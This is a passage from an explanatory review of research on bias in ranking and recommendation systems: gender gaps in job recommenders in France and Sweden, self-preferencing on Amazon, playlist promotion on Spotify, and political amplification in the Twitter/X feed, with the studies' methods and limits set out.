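where Y is a feature of the recommended job, such as its wage, and Z stands for the person's search criteria and qualifications. μ₀(Z) is what a man with those criteria would expect to get, G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and ε is random variation. The unexplained gap is τ. To estimate it, the researchers trained one model to predict Y from Z and another to predict gender from Z. They then measured how far the errors of the first model were related to those of the second, a technique known as double machine learning.

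| Women's top recommendation compared with men's | Everyone | After the first step | With the same criteria and qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | −2.3% | −1.6% | −0.4% |
| Weekly hours | −2.9 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Share in male-dominated occupations | −41 points | −22 points | −3 points |
| Share with a permanent contract | −4.0 points | −3.4 points | −1.4 points |
| Distance from home | −0.5 km | −0.2 km | +0.4 km |
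| Match with own search criteria (0 to 1) | −0.028 | −0.019 | −0.011 |

Stated criteria and qualifications explain most of the difference in wages. Bied and co-authors report that 17 percent of it is unexplained, but that figure comes from comparing the last column with the first, which covers a different set of people. Within the same population, accounting for these factors reduces the difference from 1.6 to 0.4 percent, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

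Whether MUSE served women better or worse than men also depends on the metric. It was more accurate for women, with the job they actually got among its top 20 recommendations in 36.6 percent of cases, compared with 33.3 percent for men. But its recommendations matched women's own search criteria less well than men's. A provider could document either result as its test for bias under the AI Act, which does not specify which metric to use.

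To see whether MUSE added to existing inequality, the researchers compared its recommendations with the jobs people had applied for and those they got. Among job seekers with the same criteria and qualifications, women applied for jobs paying 1.2 percent less than those men applied for, and the gap in MUSE's recommendations to the same people was 1.1 percent. Women were 14 percentage points less likely than men to apply for jobs in male-dominated occupations, but only 7 percentage points less likely to have such a job as their top recommendation. Bied and colleagues conclude that MUSE reflects existing gaps without widening them.

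Distance is an exception that they do not discuss. Women applied for jobs about 4 km closer to home than comparable men did, yet their recommended jobs were half a kilometre farther away than men's. If women care more about a short journey, as their applications suggest, MUSE did not serve this preference well. A recommender can therefore serve women poorly by treating them too much like men, as well as by treating them differently.

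Applications are also an imperfect measure of what people want. Someone who expects a rejection may not apply for a job she would like. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, express this in a model of job search. A person applies only if the job's value to her exceeds a minimum of the form

a + c/p

where p is her chance of getting the job if she applies, c reflects the cost of applying and the unpleasantness of rejection, and a depends on her other prospects. Suppose c is equivalent to €3 a month, Tom's chance is 6 percent, and Mara's is 3 percent because the employer favours men. For Tom, c/p is €50, and for Mara it is €100. A job that exceeds a by €70 a month is worth an application for Tom but not for Mara, even if they like it equally. In data on applications, this looks like a difference in preferences.

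### What it cost to make MUSE ignore gender

Even with gender left out, a second neural network, the adversary, could predict a person's gender from MUSE's internal representation. The researchers therefore retrained MUSE with a penalty that grew as the adversary's predictions became more accurate. With the strongest penalty, the adversary predicted gender correctly only 53 percent of the time, barely better than chance.

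Among people who had found jobs, the raw wage gap in recommendations fell from 1.2 to 0.1 percent. The share of hires that MUSE ranked in its top 20 fell from 35.1 to 33.5 percent, with a slightly larger drop for women (1.8 points) than for men (1.3 points). The weakest penalty achieved almost all of the reduction in the wage gap and lowered the share only to 34.6 percent, so a provider that wanted smaller gaps would have had little reason to use a stronger one.

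The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret because the test counts a recommendation as correct if an employer hired the person for that job in the past. If some employers discriminated, part of the lost accuracy comes from no longer predicting their discriminatory decisions. The rest may be a real loss to job seekers. Records of past hires cannot separate the two, so researchers would need to show people different recommendations and observe what they do.

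### A national experiment in Sweden

Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, ran such an experiment on Platsbanken, the Swedish public employment service's job board, which lists almost all vacancies in the country. Their recommender used collaborative filtering based on clicks. It used no data on gender, age or past jobs, because the employment service could not use its registers for this purpose under the usual reading of EU data protection law.

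The team randomly assigned 1.9 million users to see either a list of recommendations or the ordinary website, and randomly chose which of 605,000 vacancies could appear in the lists. The recommender could still calculate which excluded vacancies it would have shown, which gave the researchers a comparison for each recommended vacancy. They then linked users who had registered as unemployed at some point to official employment records.

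Users with recommendations clicked 44 percent more often on the recommended vacancies and 1 percent less often on others. Because recommended vacancies were a small part of all activity, total clicks rose by only 0.4 percent. The effects on applications were similar. Within six months, employment was 0.65 percent higher among users with recommendations than among those without.

Recommending a vacancy raised a person's chance of working at that workplace by 10 percent, according to one abstract of a study by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot. Another abstract, apparently a later one, gives 5 percent, and 0.6 percent for overall employment. The 10 and 5 percent figures are relative increases in a very small chance. If one person in 1,000 would have worked at a workplace without a recommendation, a recommendation raises this to between 1.05 and 1.1 in 1,000.

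Most of the 10 percent came from people taking one job instead of another. The net effect on employment at recommended workplaces was 2 percent. More applications alone would have raised employment by 3.1 percent, but the additional applications succeeded less often than usual, which reduced the gain by about 1 percentage point. Competition reduced it by only 0.05 points, although people without recommendations were 1.5 percent less likely to get the jobs that the system had recommended to others.

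These results establish that what a recommender shows can change who works where, so biased recommendations can affect people's employment. The effect of a recommendation was twice as large for people who were young, unemployed or had little education, so they have the most to lose from poor recommendations. A service that gives these groups worse lists could do more harm than its average accuracy suggests.

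### Two experiments in France

The two French experiments in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* compared recommenders with one another and had no group without recommendations, so they cannot show what effect recommendations have compared with none.

In March 2022, the employment service emailed 102,314 job seekers, and 18,947 of them opened a list of ten vacancies. One of five methods, chosen at random, produced each list. One method ranked jobs by how well they matched the person's stated criteria, another ranked them by the predicted chance of a hire, and the other three combined the two. On average, the job with the best predicted chance of a hire ranked 2,027th by stated criteria.

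People clicked on 4.2 percent of the vacancies chosen by stated criteria and applied for 0.45 percent. An even mix of this method and the one based on predicted hires raised clicks by about 15 percent. Applications were about 16 percent higher with the mix and with the predicted-hires method alone, though the evidence for that increase was weak. Only three people are known to have got a job through the recommendations, too few to compare the methods. In a second experiment, with 30,973 participants in June 2023, methods that also used predicted applications got substantially more clicks and applications than the two basic methods.

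Bied and colleagues argue that a recommender should rank jobs by neither clicks nor hires alone, but by the expected benefit to the job seeker. In their model, the value of showing someone a vacancy is

Γ = p × σ log(1 + e^(Δ/σ))

where Δ is the amount by which the job's value exceeds the minimum worth applying for, and σ reflects how much individual tastes vary. If applying costs nothing and tastes do not vary, this comes down to the chance of getting the job multiplied by the gain from having it.

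This rule is designed to help each job seeker, but it can pass on employers' discrimination. Suppose Mara and Tom would each gain €500 a month over their present prospects from a supervisor's job and €300 from an office job. Tom has a 6 percent chance of getting each job. Mara has a 6 percent chance of getting the office job but only a 3 percent chance of getting the supervisor's job, because that employer prefers men.

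| | Supervisor | Office | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 6% × €500 = €30 | 6% × €300 = €18 | Supervisor |
| Mara | 3% × €500 = €15 | 6% × €300 = €18 | Office |

Each gets the list that is best for them at the time, and Mara's has the lower-paid job at the top. If the service ranks jobs this way for all women, few will apply to be supervisors, and the next round of data will contain even fewer women in such jobs. A rule that required equal exposure would give Mara a slightly worse list now for a chance to change that pattern. Whether that is fair depends on who should bear the burden of employers' discrimination, which the model does not cover. The model also leaves out competition between applicants, which matters if a service recommends the same vacancy to many people.

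### From a recommendation to lost income

A biased recommendation costs someone money only if the person sees a worse set of vacancies, applies for different jobs as a result, gets a different job or none, and earns less than she otherwise would have. The studies cover different steps in this process.

| Link | Measured? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gender changes what a person sees | Yes | Paired profiles in China, with 12.4% of recommendations differing |
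| What a person sees changes her applications | Yes | Higher applications for recommended jobs in Sweden, and weaker evidence from France |
| Her applications change where she works | Yes, for recommendations in general | A 5 to 10% higher chance of working at a recommended workplace in Sweden |
| Where she works changes her pay | Only indirectly | In France, women got jobs with advertised wages 1% below those of men with the same criteria and qualifications |

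The links cannot be combined into an estimate, because they come from different countries, systems and groups of people. The Chinese profiles were fictitious and MUSE was not in use, so neither audit could measure what happened to anyone afterwards. The Swedish experiment measured employment, but it compared recommendations with no recommendations rather than biased recommendations with fair ones. The French wage gap among people who found jobs has many causes besides any recommender.

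An illustration shows how much depends on the later links. Suppose a biased recommender withholds vacancies from women that it shows to comparable men, and that this happens a million times. The loss to women is

missed showings × extra applications per showing × jobs per application × pay lost per job.

The exposure gap is the same in all three columns below, and only the other assumptions differ.

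| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra applications per 1,000 showings | 1 | 4.5 | 10 |
| Applications that lead to a job | 0.3% | 2% | 6% |
| Jobs that women miss | 3 | 90 | 600 |
| Pay lost per job, each month for a year | €20 | €200 | €1,000 |
| Total loss to women | €720 | €216,000 | €7.2 million |

Some of these values are based on the first French experiment. People applied for about 4.5 of every 1,000 vacancies on the lists based on stated criteria. The middle column assumes that none would have found those vacancies on their own, while the low column assumes that most would have. The recommender's median predicted chance of success was 2 percent for jobs chosen by stated criteria and 6 percent for those chosen by predicted hires. But the records show only three hires from roughly 900 applications, or about 0.3 percent, perhaps partly because they miss some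 hires. The other figures, including all the pay losses, are invented. A loss of €20 would fit women who soon found a similar job, and €1,000 would fit women who mostly stayed unemployed.

The highest total is 10,000 times the lowest, so knowing the exposure gap alone is almost no help in estimating its cost. Even the sign of the cost is uncertain, because a list has a fixed number of places and a woman who misses one vacancy sees another instead. If the replacement pays less but is easier to get, she may be better off in the short run. If a man takes each job that a woman misses, total pay may hardly change, even though the women lose just as much.

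Measuring effects on hiring and pay takes a very large sample. An experiment with almost 19,000 participants in France produced three known hires, while one in Sweden needed 1.9 million users to detect a difference of less than 1 percent in employment. The Swedish records also contain monthly earnings from each employer. With that kind of data, an employment service could randomly assign half its users to a standard recommender and half to a corrected one, then compare the effect on women's and men's pay.

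## The ranking of products on Amazon and songs on Spotify

Shops and music services record every sale and stream, so researchers can estimate what a better position is worth more easily than they can estimate the wages people lose when they aren't shown a job vacancy. The suspected cause of bias is also different. Amazon competes with the other sellers on its marketplace, which gives it a reason to put its own offers first. Economists call this practice self-preferencing, and it can occur in search results as well as in recommendations, since Amazon chooses the order of both.

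### No neutral ranking to compare with

To call a ranking biased, an economist needs some idea of what the order should have been. An unfiltered list of everything on sale is not a useful benchmark, according to Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, because selecting and ordering offers is part of the service. In their simplest example, a platform ranks offers by

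s = v − αp

where v is the estimated value of the offer to the user, p is its price, and α determines how much the price counts. If α is 1, the platform ranks by consumer surplus, which is what the buyer gains after paying. If α is 0, it ignores the price. This maximises the combined gain of buyers and sellers if all the items cost the same to supply, because a higher price only moves money from one to the other.

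Suppose a shop offers three kettles that each cost the seller $10 to supply, and a shopper buys whichever comes first.

| Kettle | Value to shopper | Price | Shopper's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 | $30 | $10 | $20 |
| B | $34 | $20 | $14 | $10 |
| C | $32 | $22 | $10 | $12 |

Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) define a ranking as biased if its results fall below the frontier of outcomes that maximise a weighted sum of seller and consumer surplus. For example, among three kettles, B should come first if only the shopper's gain counts, and A if the shopper's and seller's gains count equally. C should never come first, because A is just as good for the shopper and better for the seller. If the platform owns C and ranks it first, the ranking is biased whatever the weights. If it owns A and ranks it first, critics must defend a particular weighting before they can call the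 ranking biased.

A stricter benchmark is what an independent adviser would recommend. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) contrasts this with fifteen other objectives a platform may pursue, such as selling its own products, selling advertising space and keeping users engaged. Sellers and users often can't tell from a ranking which of these objectives produced it.

Economists therefore test for bias indirectly. They either compare the positions of products that look equally good, or compare how well products do once they have the same position.

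### Amazon's brands in search results

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, compared positions. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States, who installed a browser extension that recorded what they saw. The data covers 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 search results. The team then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates how each feature is related to position when the others stay the same:

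position = a × Amazon brand + b × sponsored + c × other features

The first two features are 1 for yes and 0 for no. The others include price, ratings, delivery speed and how closely the product's title matches the search. The formula compares each product only with others in the same search.

Amazon's brands ranked 6.2 places higher than competing products before the team accounted for the other features, and 3.8 places higher afterward. Sponsored products, whose sellers pay for prominence, ranked 6.6 places higher. Across several versions of the test, the advantage of Amazon's brands was 30 to 60 percent as large as that of sponsored products. Other well-known brands, such as Duracell, had no clear advantage, so familiarity alone does not explain the gap.

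A difference of a few places in the ranking can matter, because shoppers did not go past the first page in 72 percent of searches. But only a fifth of the searches returned any Amazon brand, so this form of self-preferencing could not have harmed rival sellers in most searches.

Amazon could reply that its products rank higher because they suit shoppers better. It knows how often people click on and buy each product and could reasonably use this data in its rankings, but the researchers could not see it. If shoppers buy Amazon's batteries more often than the price and ratings would suggest, a ranking designed purely for shoppers would also place them higher.

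*Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (Waldfogel, 2024) found a much larger gap of 24 places between Amazon's products and others in over 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. Waldfogel accounted for only basic product features, so more of the gap could reflect real differences between products. The timing of a fall in the gap is better evidence that Amazon favoured its own products. The gap fell from about 30 places soon after September 2023, when the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act, which bans the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. Amazon's products are unlikely to have become less appealing at that moment, so the company probably changed how it ranked them. This does not establish that the earlier order was worse for shoppers.

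Position is also an incomplete measure, because a comparison of the products still listed would miss those that no longer appear. May (2025), in *Amazon dialed down self-preferencing amid EU, US scrutiny, economist says*, reports research finding that some Amazon products began disappearing from the company's search results altogether in 2023.

### The same product when Amazon runs out

Chen and Tsai (2021), in *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a way to hold the product constant. They studied "Frequently Bought Together", a box on a product's page that recommends up to two other products. Between December 2019 and February 2020, they recorded its recommendations five times for 6.7 million products. Among the most popular tenth of products, those that Amazon sold received 7.2 recommendations on average, compared with 3.8 for those that only other sellers offered.

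Amazon sells many products that other sellers also offer on its site. When Amazon temporarily runs out of one, shoppers can still buy the identical product from another seller, but Chen and Tsai found that the chance of a given page recommending it fell by 8 percentage points. By their estimates, a 20 percent price rise would lower that chance by only about 0.25 points. They found almost no change when independent sellers entered or left the market for a product. They reported the same 8-point drop in the version of their paper published in 2024.

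The researchers explain the financial motive with an example. Amazon receives roughly 70 percent of the revenue from products that it sells alongside other sellers, but only about 15 percent, as commission, from products that only other sellers offer. Suppose two products, one of each kind, both have a profit margin of $10, and a shopper has a 5 percent chance of buying the first and a 20 percent chance of buying the second.

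- Recommending the first earns Amazon 0.05 × 0.70 × $10 = 35 cents on average.
- Recommending the second earns it 0.20 × 0.15 × $10 = 30 cents.

Amazon therefore earns more by recommending the product the shopper is a quarter as likely to buy. Chen and Tsai point out that software trained to increase profit could produce this result without anyone at Amazon intending it.

Differences in product quality can't explain the drop, but differences in service might, because shoppers may trust Amazon's delivery more than an independent seller's. To check this, the researchers looked separately at products with at least one independent seller that used Amazon's warehouses and delivery. The chance of a recommendation still fell by 6.5 percentage points. This considerably weakens the explanation based on service, although such sellers may still differ from Amazon in other ways, such as how much stock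 they hold. The test also can't include products that only Amazon sells, such as most of its own brands, because nobody can buy them when Amazon runs out.

Chen and Tsai also measured how much more closely the sales of two products moved together when one product's page recommended the other. This effect was 50 to 85 percent larger when the recommended product came only from independent sellers. If Amazon had chosen recommendations purely for fit, recommending its own products should have had about as large an effect. This comparison is less reliable than the one based on stockouts because it involves different products, though the researchers matched them on sales and number of sellers.

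*What's in the Box?* estimates the cost to sellers. It examines another box, "Similar item to consider", which often recommends alternatives to Amazon Basics products on Amazon's US site but systematically leaves them out on the Canadian site. Products that qualified for a recommendation in the United States but did not get one in Canada lost 11 percent of their sales volume. At that rate, a seller who would otherwise have sold 1,000 units a month at $20 each would lose $2,200 in monthly revenue.

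### What shoppers gain or lose

Shoppers do not necessarily lose when sellers do. *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) reports a field experiment in which a browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one random group of shoppers, hid an equal number of randomly chosen products from a second, and left the site unchanged for a third. In total, 1,549 people completed shopping tasks, choosing products such as batteries, socks and toilet paper. One in three of them would receive a product they had picked, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

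Hiding Amazon's brands reduced their share of the chosen products from 9 to 2 percent. People chose alternatives with similar prices, star ratings and delivery times, but with about a third fewer reviews. They did not search longer, and they did not use other shops more over the next eight weeks.

The team then used people's choices to build a model of demand and estimate consumer surplus in dollars.

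| Change to the search results | Consumer surplus per search | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.22 | – |
| Remove Amazon's brands | $3.04 | −5.5% |
| Remove as many random products | $3.11 | −3.2% |
| Move Amazon's brands down four places | $3.21 | −0.33% |

After Farronato and colleagues accounted for features visible to shoppers, Amazon's products still had an advantage of four places. When they also accounted for the products' hidden appeal, as estimated by the model, the advantage fell to about two places. The products' greater appeal to shoppers therefore explains about half of the gap. Yet moving the products down by two places made shoppers slightly worse off on average. Farronato and colleagues explain that some people, particularly those who have bought Amazon's brands before, strongly prefer them and benefit from finding them near the top. A ranking based on average appeal ignores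 these differences in taste.

The estimated loss of one cent per search is close to zero, and it depends on an assumption about how strongly shoppers react to prices. The experiment therefore provides little reason to expect a ban on self-preferencing in search results to help shoppers in the short run. It covers only product types with many close substitutes and people who shop on a computer. One of the researchers, Andrey Fradkin, took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team completed the work.

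The longer-run effect could differ. Franck and Peitz distinguish comparisons that hold the market fixed from those that let sellers respond to a new ranking rule, and warn that the two can produce opposite results for welfare. The model in the field experiment lets sellers change their prices, but not improve their products, enter the market or leave it. If a fairer chance of reaching the top encouraged a rival to develop a better battery, the table would not include that benefit.

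### What a place on a playlist is worth

On Spotify, songs compete for places on playlists, and Spotify runs most of the popular ones. Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020), in *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, estimated how much being on a playlist adds to a song's streams. A simple comparison of songs on and off a playlist would exaggerate the effect, because Spotify's staff choose songs they expect to succeed.

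For Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers in 2017, the researchers measured how much a song's daily streams changed when it joined or left the list. For the Global Top 50, which software compiles from the previous day's streams, they compared songs just above and just below the cut-off. Songs join New Music Friday when they are new and have no earlier streams to compare. Since each country has its own version of this list, the researchers compared the same song's streams in countries where it had different ranks.

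| Place | Chosen by | Extra streams | Revenue at $6 to $8 per 1,000 streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's Top Hits | Staff | Almost 20 million | About $120,000–160,000 |
| First on the US New Music Friday | Staff | About 14 million | $84,000–112,000 |
| Global Top 50 | Software | About 3 million | $18,000–24,000 |

The revenue column is only illustrative, since Spotify does not pay a fixed rate per stream. Spotify pays the rights holders, and the musician may receive only a small part of the money.

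For Today's Top Hits, the extra streams make up almost a quarter of the total for a typical song on the list. They benefit that song but not necessarily musicians as a whole, because people who play it may be listening less to other songs.

Staff chose the songs for 24 of the 25 most-followed playlists on Spotify. A bias in those lists would therefore come from human judgement, even though they appear in the same app as automated recommendations. Human choices can also affect the automated lists, because a song that gains streams from Today's Top Hits has a better chance of entering the Global Top 50.

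### The outcome test

Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2021), in *Playlisting Favorites*, examined whether the curators of New Music Friday were biased. They used an outcome test, which treats a song's rank as the curators' assessment of its prospects. A ranking is biased against a group if that group's songs later do better than other songs with the same rank. For example, if women's songs in tenth place later get more streams than men's songs in tenth place, the curators have underrated the women's songs.

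This test deals with the main weakness of comparing positions. A researcher doesn't need to measure everything that makes a song appealing, because its appeal should affect its later streams. The promotion a song gets from its rank doesn't distort the comparison either, provided that tenth place helps both groups equally.

Converting a difference in streams into a number of places requires removing the effect of rank itself. According to the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief* on the study, a song's rank causes about half of the relationship between rank and streams. Suppose that songs get 4 percent fewer streams for each place further down the list, and the lower placing causes half of this drop. The songs' appeal then accounts for only 2 percent per place. If independent songs get 4 percent fewer streams than major-label songs of the same rank, the curators have put them two places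 too high, not the one place that the full 4 percent drop would give.

Data from 2017 indicated that songs from independent labels ranked about two places higher on Spotify than their later streams warranted, and songs by women about 1.4 places higher, although the evidence for women was weaker. Some people in the music industry had suspected the opposite bias, towards the major labels, which owned shares in Spotify, and against women.

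Women can rank favourably on one playlist and still do poorly on Spotify overall. In *Playlisting Favorites*, an earlier study of 2017 data, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel (2018) reported that women made up about a fifth of the most successful artists. They attributed women's low share of streams mainly to the low share of songs by women entering the platform. Changing the playlists alone would not correct that imbalance.

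Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024), in *Platform Power Struggle*, found that independent labels' share of Spotify's promotion of new music later rose, from 38 percent in late 2017 to 55 percent by early 2020. Compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's playlists promoted new independent songs more than their later success justified. This may favour small providers, but it could also serve Spotify's interests by making the company less dependent on three powerful suppliers, the major labels. The shift towards independent music helps explain why the major labels' share of Spotify's royalties fell over the same period.

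The outcome test also has a weakness, because it treats streams as a neutral measure of merit. If some listeners skip songs by women out of prejudice, those songs get fewer streams, and ranking them fairly looks like favouritism towards women. Major labels may also spend more on advertising or win places on other playlists. Their songs would then get more streams than independent songs of the same rank, even if the curators had judged both correctly. The test also can't detect bias against songs that never made the list.

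### How a biased ranking can harm competition

Competition authorities need a theory of harm as well as evidence of favouritism. A theory of harm explains how a practice damages competition and consumers. Franck and Peitz describe two main kinds in their October paper.

The first is foreclosure, in which a platform weakens its own competitors or the competitors of an offer it favours. It might steer shoppers away from a rival's kettle that had been keeping down the price of the platform's own kettle. It might also demote sellers who charge less on their own websites, so that shoppers have less reason to buy elsewhere.

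The second is exploitation, where a platform uses its rankings to extract more money from users or sellers. It might steer shoppers towards offers that earn it more, as in the example with 35 and 30 cents, or make unpaid results less useful so that sellers have to buy advertising. A firm can do this without favouring one seller over another. In *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025), a firm with no competitors recommends its product to some people who would be better off without it. Self-preferencing is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, and evidence of a higher rank is not enough to identify which kind of harm is occurring, if any.

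Competition can also suffer when a platform tries to give users what they want. Fletcher, Ormosi and Savani (2023), in *Recommender Systems and Supplier Competition on Platforms*, trace this to biases from incomplete data and feedback loops. Suppose a new company makes a better kettle, but the recommender has no sales record for it and keeps recommending an established company's kettle. The established company faces less competition, so it has less reason to lower its price or improve its product.

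Fletcher and colleagues expect such biases to make markets more concentrated and harder to enter, raise prices, and reduce variety and innovation. They reason from first principles and do not measure these effects. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues find in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations, and Competition* that recommenders can increase concentration and prices, but can also match people with better products and save them time searching.

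The Digital Markets Act's ban on self-preferencing would do little to help the maker of a new kettle ranked below an established one from another independent company. A shop could test for bias against new products by giving a random sample of them the positions that established products usually occupy. If the new products sold better than the recommender had predicted, while its predictions for established products were accurate, the recommender would have been underrating new products.

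## Political posts in the ranked feed of Twitter and X

A social network has no record of how a political post changes its readers' opinions. Studies of Twitter, which became X in July 2023, therefore either measure whose posts the ranked feed shows more often or change what people see and survey them afterwards.

Until 2016 Twitter showed people posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. It then introduced a ranked feed, in which a model prioritises the posts it predicts will be most relevant to each user and adds some from accounts the user doesn't follow.

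### Twitter's experiment on politicians' reach

When Twitter introduced ranking, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological feed. Huszár, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of users who had the ranked feed. They followed 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. Their measure starts from reach, the number of different people who see at least one post from a given set:

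amplification = (share of ranked-feed users reached ÷ share of chronological-feed users reached) − 1

If a party's posts reach 10 percent of people with the ranked feed and 5 percent of those with the chronological feed, its amplification is 100 percent.

All the major parties gained reach from ranking. In the United States, Japan, Britain, France, Spain and Canada, the largest mainstream party of the right gained significantly more than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167 percent and the Liberals 43 percent. In Britain, the Conservatives gained 176 percent and Labour 112 percent. Germany showed no significant difference. Parties of the far left and far right generally gained less than moderate ones.

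For US news outlets, the result depended on who classified their political leaning. Under one set of ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. Under another, ranking amplified the partisan left clearly less than the other categories, which differed little from each other.

The advantage of the right also disappeared when the team compared individual politicians instead of parties. Amplification varied widely within each party and had no significant association with party membership. The party and individual results can both be correct, because politicians in the same party may reach the same people, who count only once toward the party's reach. Suppose 100 people have a chronological feed, another 100 have a ranked one, and two parties have two politicians each. Every politician reaches 10 people in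 the chronological feed and 20 in the ranked one, an amplification of 100 percent. In the chronological feed, nobody sees more than one politician, so each party reaches 20 people. In the ranked feed, 10 people see both left-wing politicians, so their party reaches 30 people. The right-wing politicians reach 40 different people. The left's amplification is therefore 50 percent and the right's is 100 percent, although all four politicians were amplified equally.

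A party that wants to reach as many voters as possible will care about the group figure, while a politician who suspects unfair treatment will care about the individual one. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) warns that the choice between these figures can by itself determine whether a study finds skew.

These results come from a system that no longer exists. Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve its ranking, and Elon Musk bought the company in 2022. A newer audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), compared X's ranked "For You" feed with its "Following" feed. Political posts made up 38 percent of the Following feed and about 43 percent of For You. Ranking amplified right-leaning posts for accounts of every political leaning, but did not significantly amplify left-leaning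 ones. These figures are shares of a feed, so they are not comparable with those on politicians' reach.

### Angry posts and what users say they want

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 806 US Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, and the team retrieved the ten latest posts from the accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, in random order.

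| Ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about those opponents after each post | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political posts | −0.18 |

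According to the company's own tests, people spend more time on Twitter with the ranked feed. For political posts, however, the last row shows that the ranked feed did worse on users' stated preferences. Someone may reply to an infuriating post and still wish the service had not shown it.

Ranking by stated preference also has a drawback, as it can reduce people's exposure to the other political side. Milli and colleagues selected the ten posts each person most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that person had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it had fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the reader's opponents stayed about the same. With a larger pool of posts, people might have picked civil posts by their opponents.

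The survey recorded reactions to single posts, and those reactions may fade within minutes. To find out whether a feed changes people's attitudes, researchers have to alter the feed for longer and ask about opinions separately.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reranked posts expressing partisan animosity in X feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They measured affective polarization, or hostility towards supporters of the opposing party, with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate their warmth towards those supporters from 0 to 100 degrees.

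The study had 1,256 participants and lasted ten days, with no change to the feed for the first three. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for political violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. In one experiment, a browser extension moved these posts far down some participants' feeds, and in the other it inserted more of them. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.

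Moving hostile posts down the feed cut people's exposure to them by 91 percent and made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party's supporters (95 percent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Adding hostile posts made people 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The researchers compare a change of this size to roughly three years of change in the United States. Both intervals are wide and nearly include zero, but the two experiments support each other because their effects went in opposite directions. Anger and sadness also changed while people were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

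Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in likes, reposts or time spent on X. Their experiment is strong evidence that hostile posts affect feelings, but it did not test whether X's own ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would.

### Switching X's ranking on and off

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues report an experiment from the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the experiment and the rest the ranked one, so the team could measure the effect of turning ranking on separately from the effect of turning it off.

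| Outcome, in standard deviations | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All these political opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

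All the effects of switching ranking on were statistically significant except the last, while none of the effects of switching it off were significant. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. In raw figures, 41 percent of those who switched to the ranked feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably.

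The team also found that conservative posts made up 17.1 percent of the ranked feed and 14.6 percent of the chronological one. The liberal share differed less, at 33 percent of the ranked feed and 32 percent of the chronological one, but liberal posts were still almost twice as common as conservative posts in the ranked feed. Ranking can therefore favour one side in relative terms while the other side remains more visible.

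The share of posts from news organisations changed more, falling from 27 to 11 percent, while posts from political activists and entertainment posts became more common. Because the experiment replaced the entire feed, it can't establish which change shifted people's opinions. Losing news reports may have mattered as much as seeing a few more conservative posts.

### Why experiments on Facebook and Instagram found no effect

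Earlier experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election had suggested that ranking has little effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw different content, but their political knowledge, affective polarization and views on issues did not change significantly. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from sources that shared their politics and also found no effect on polarization.

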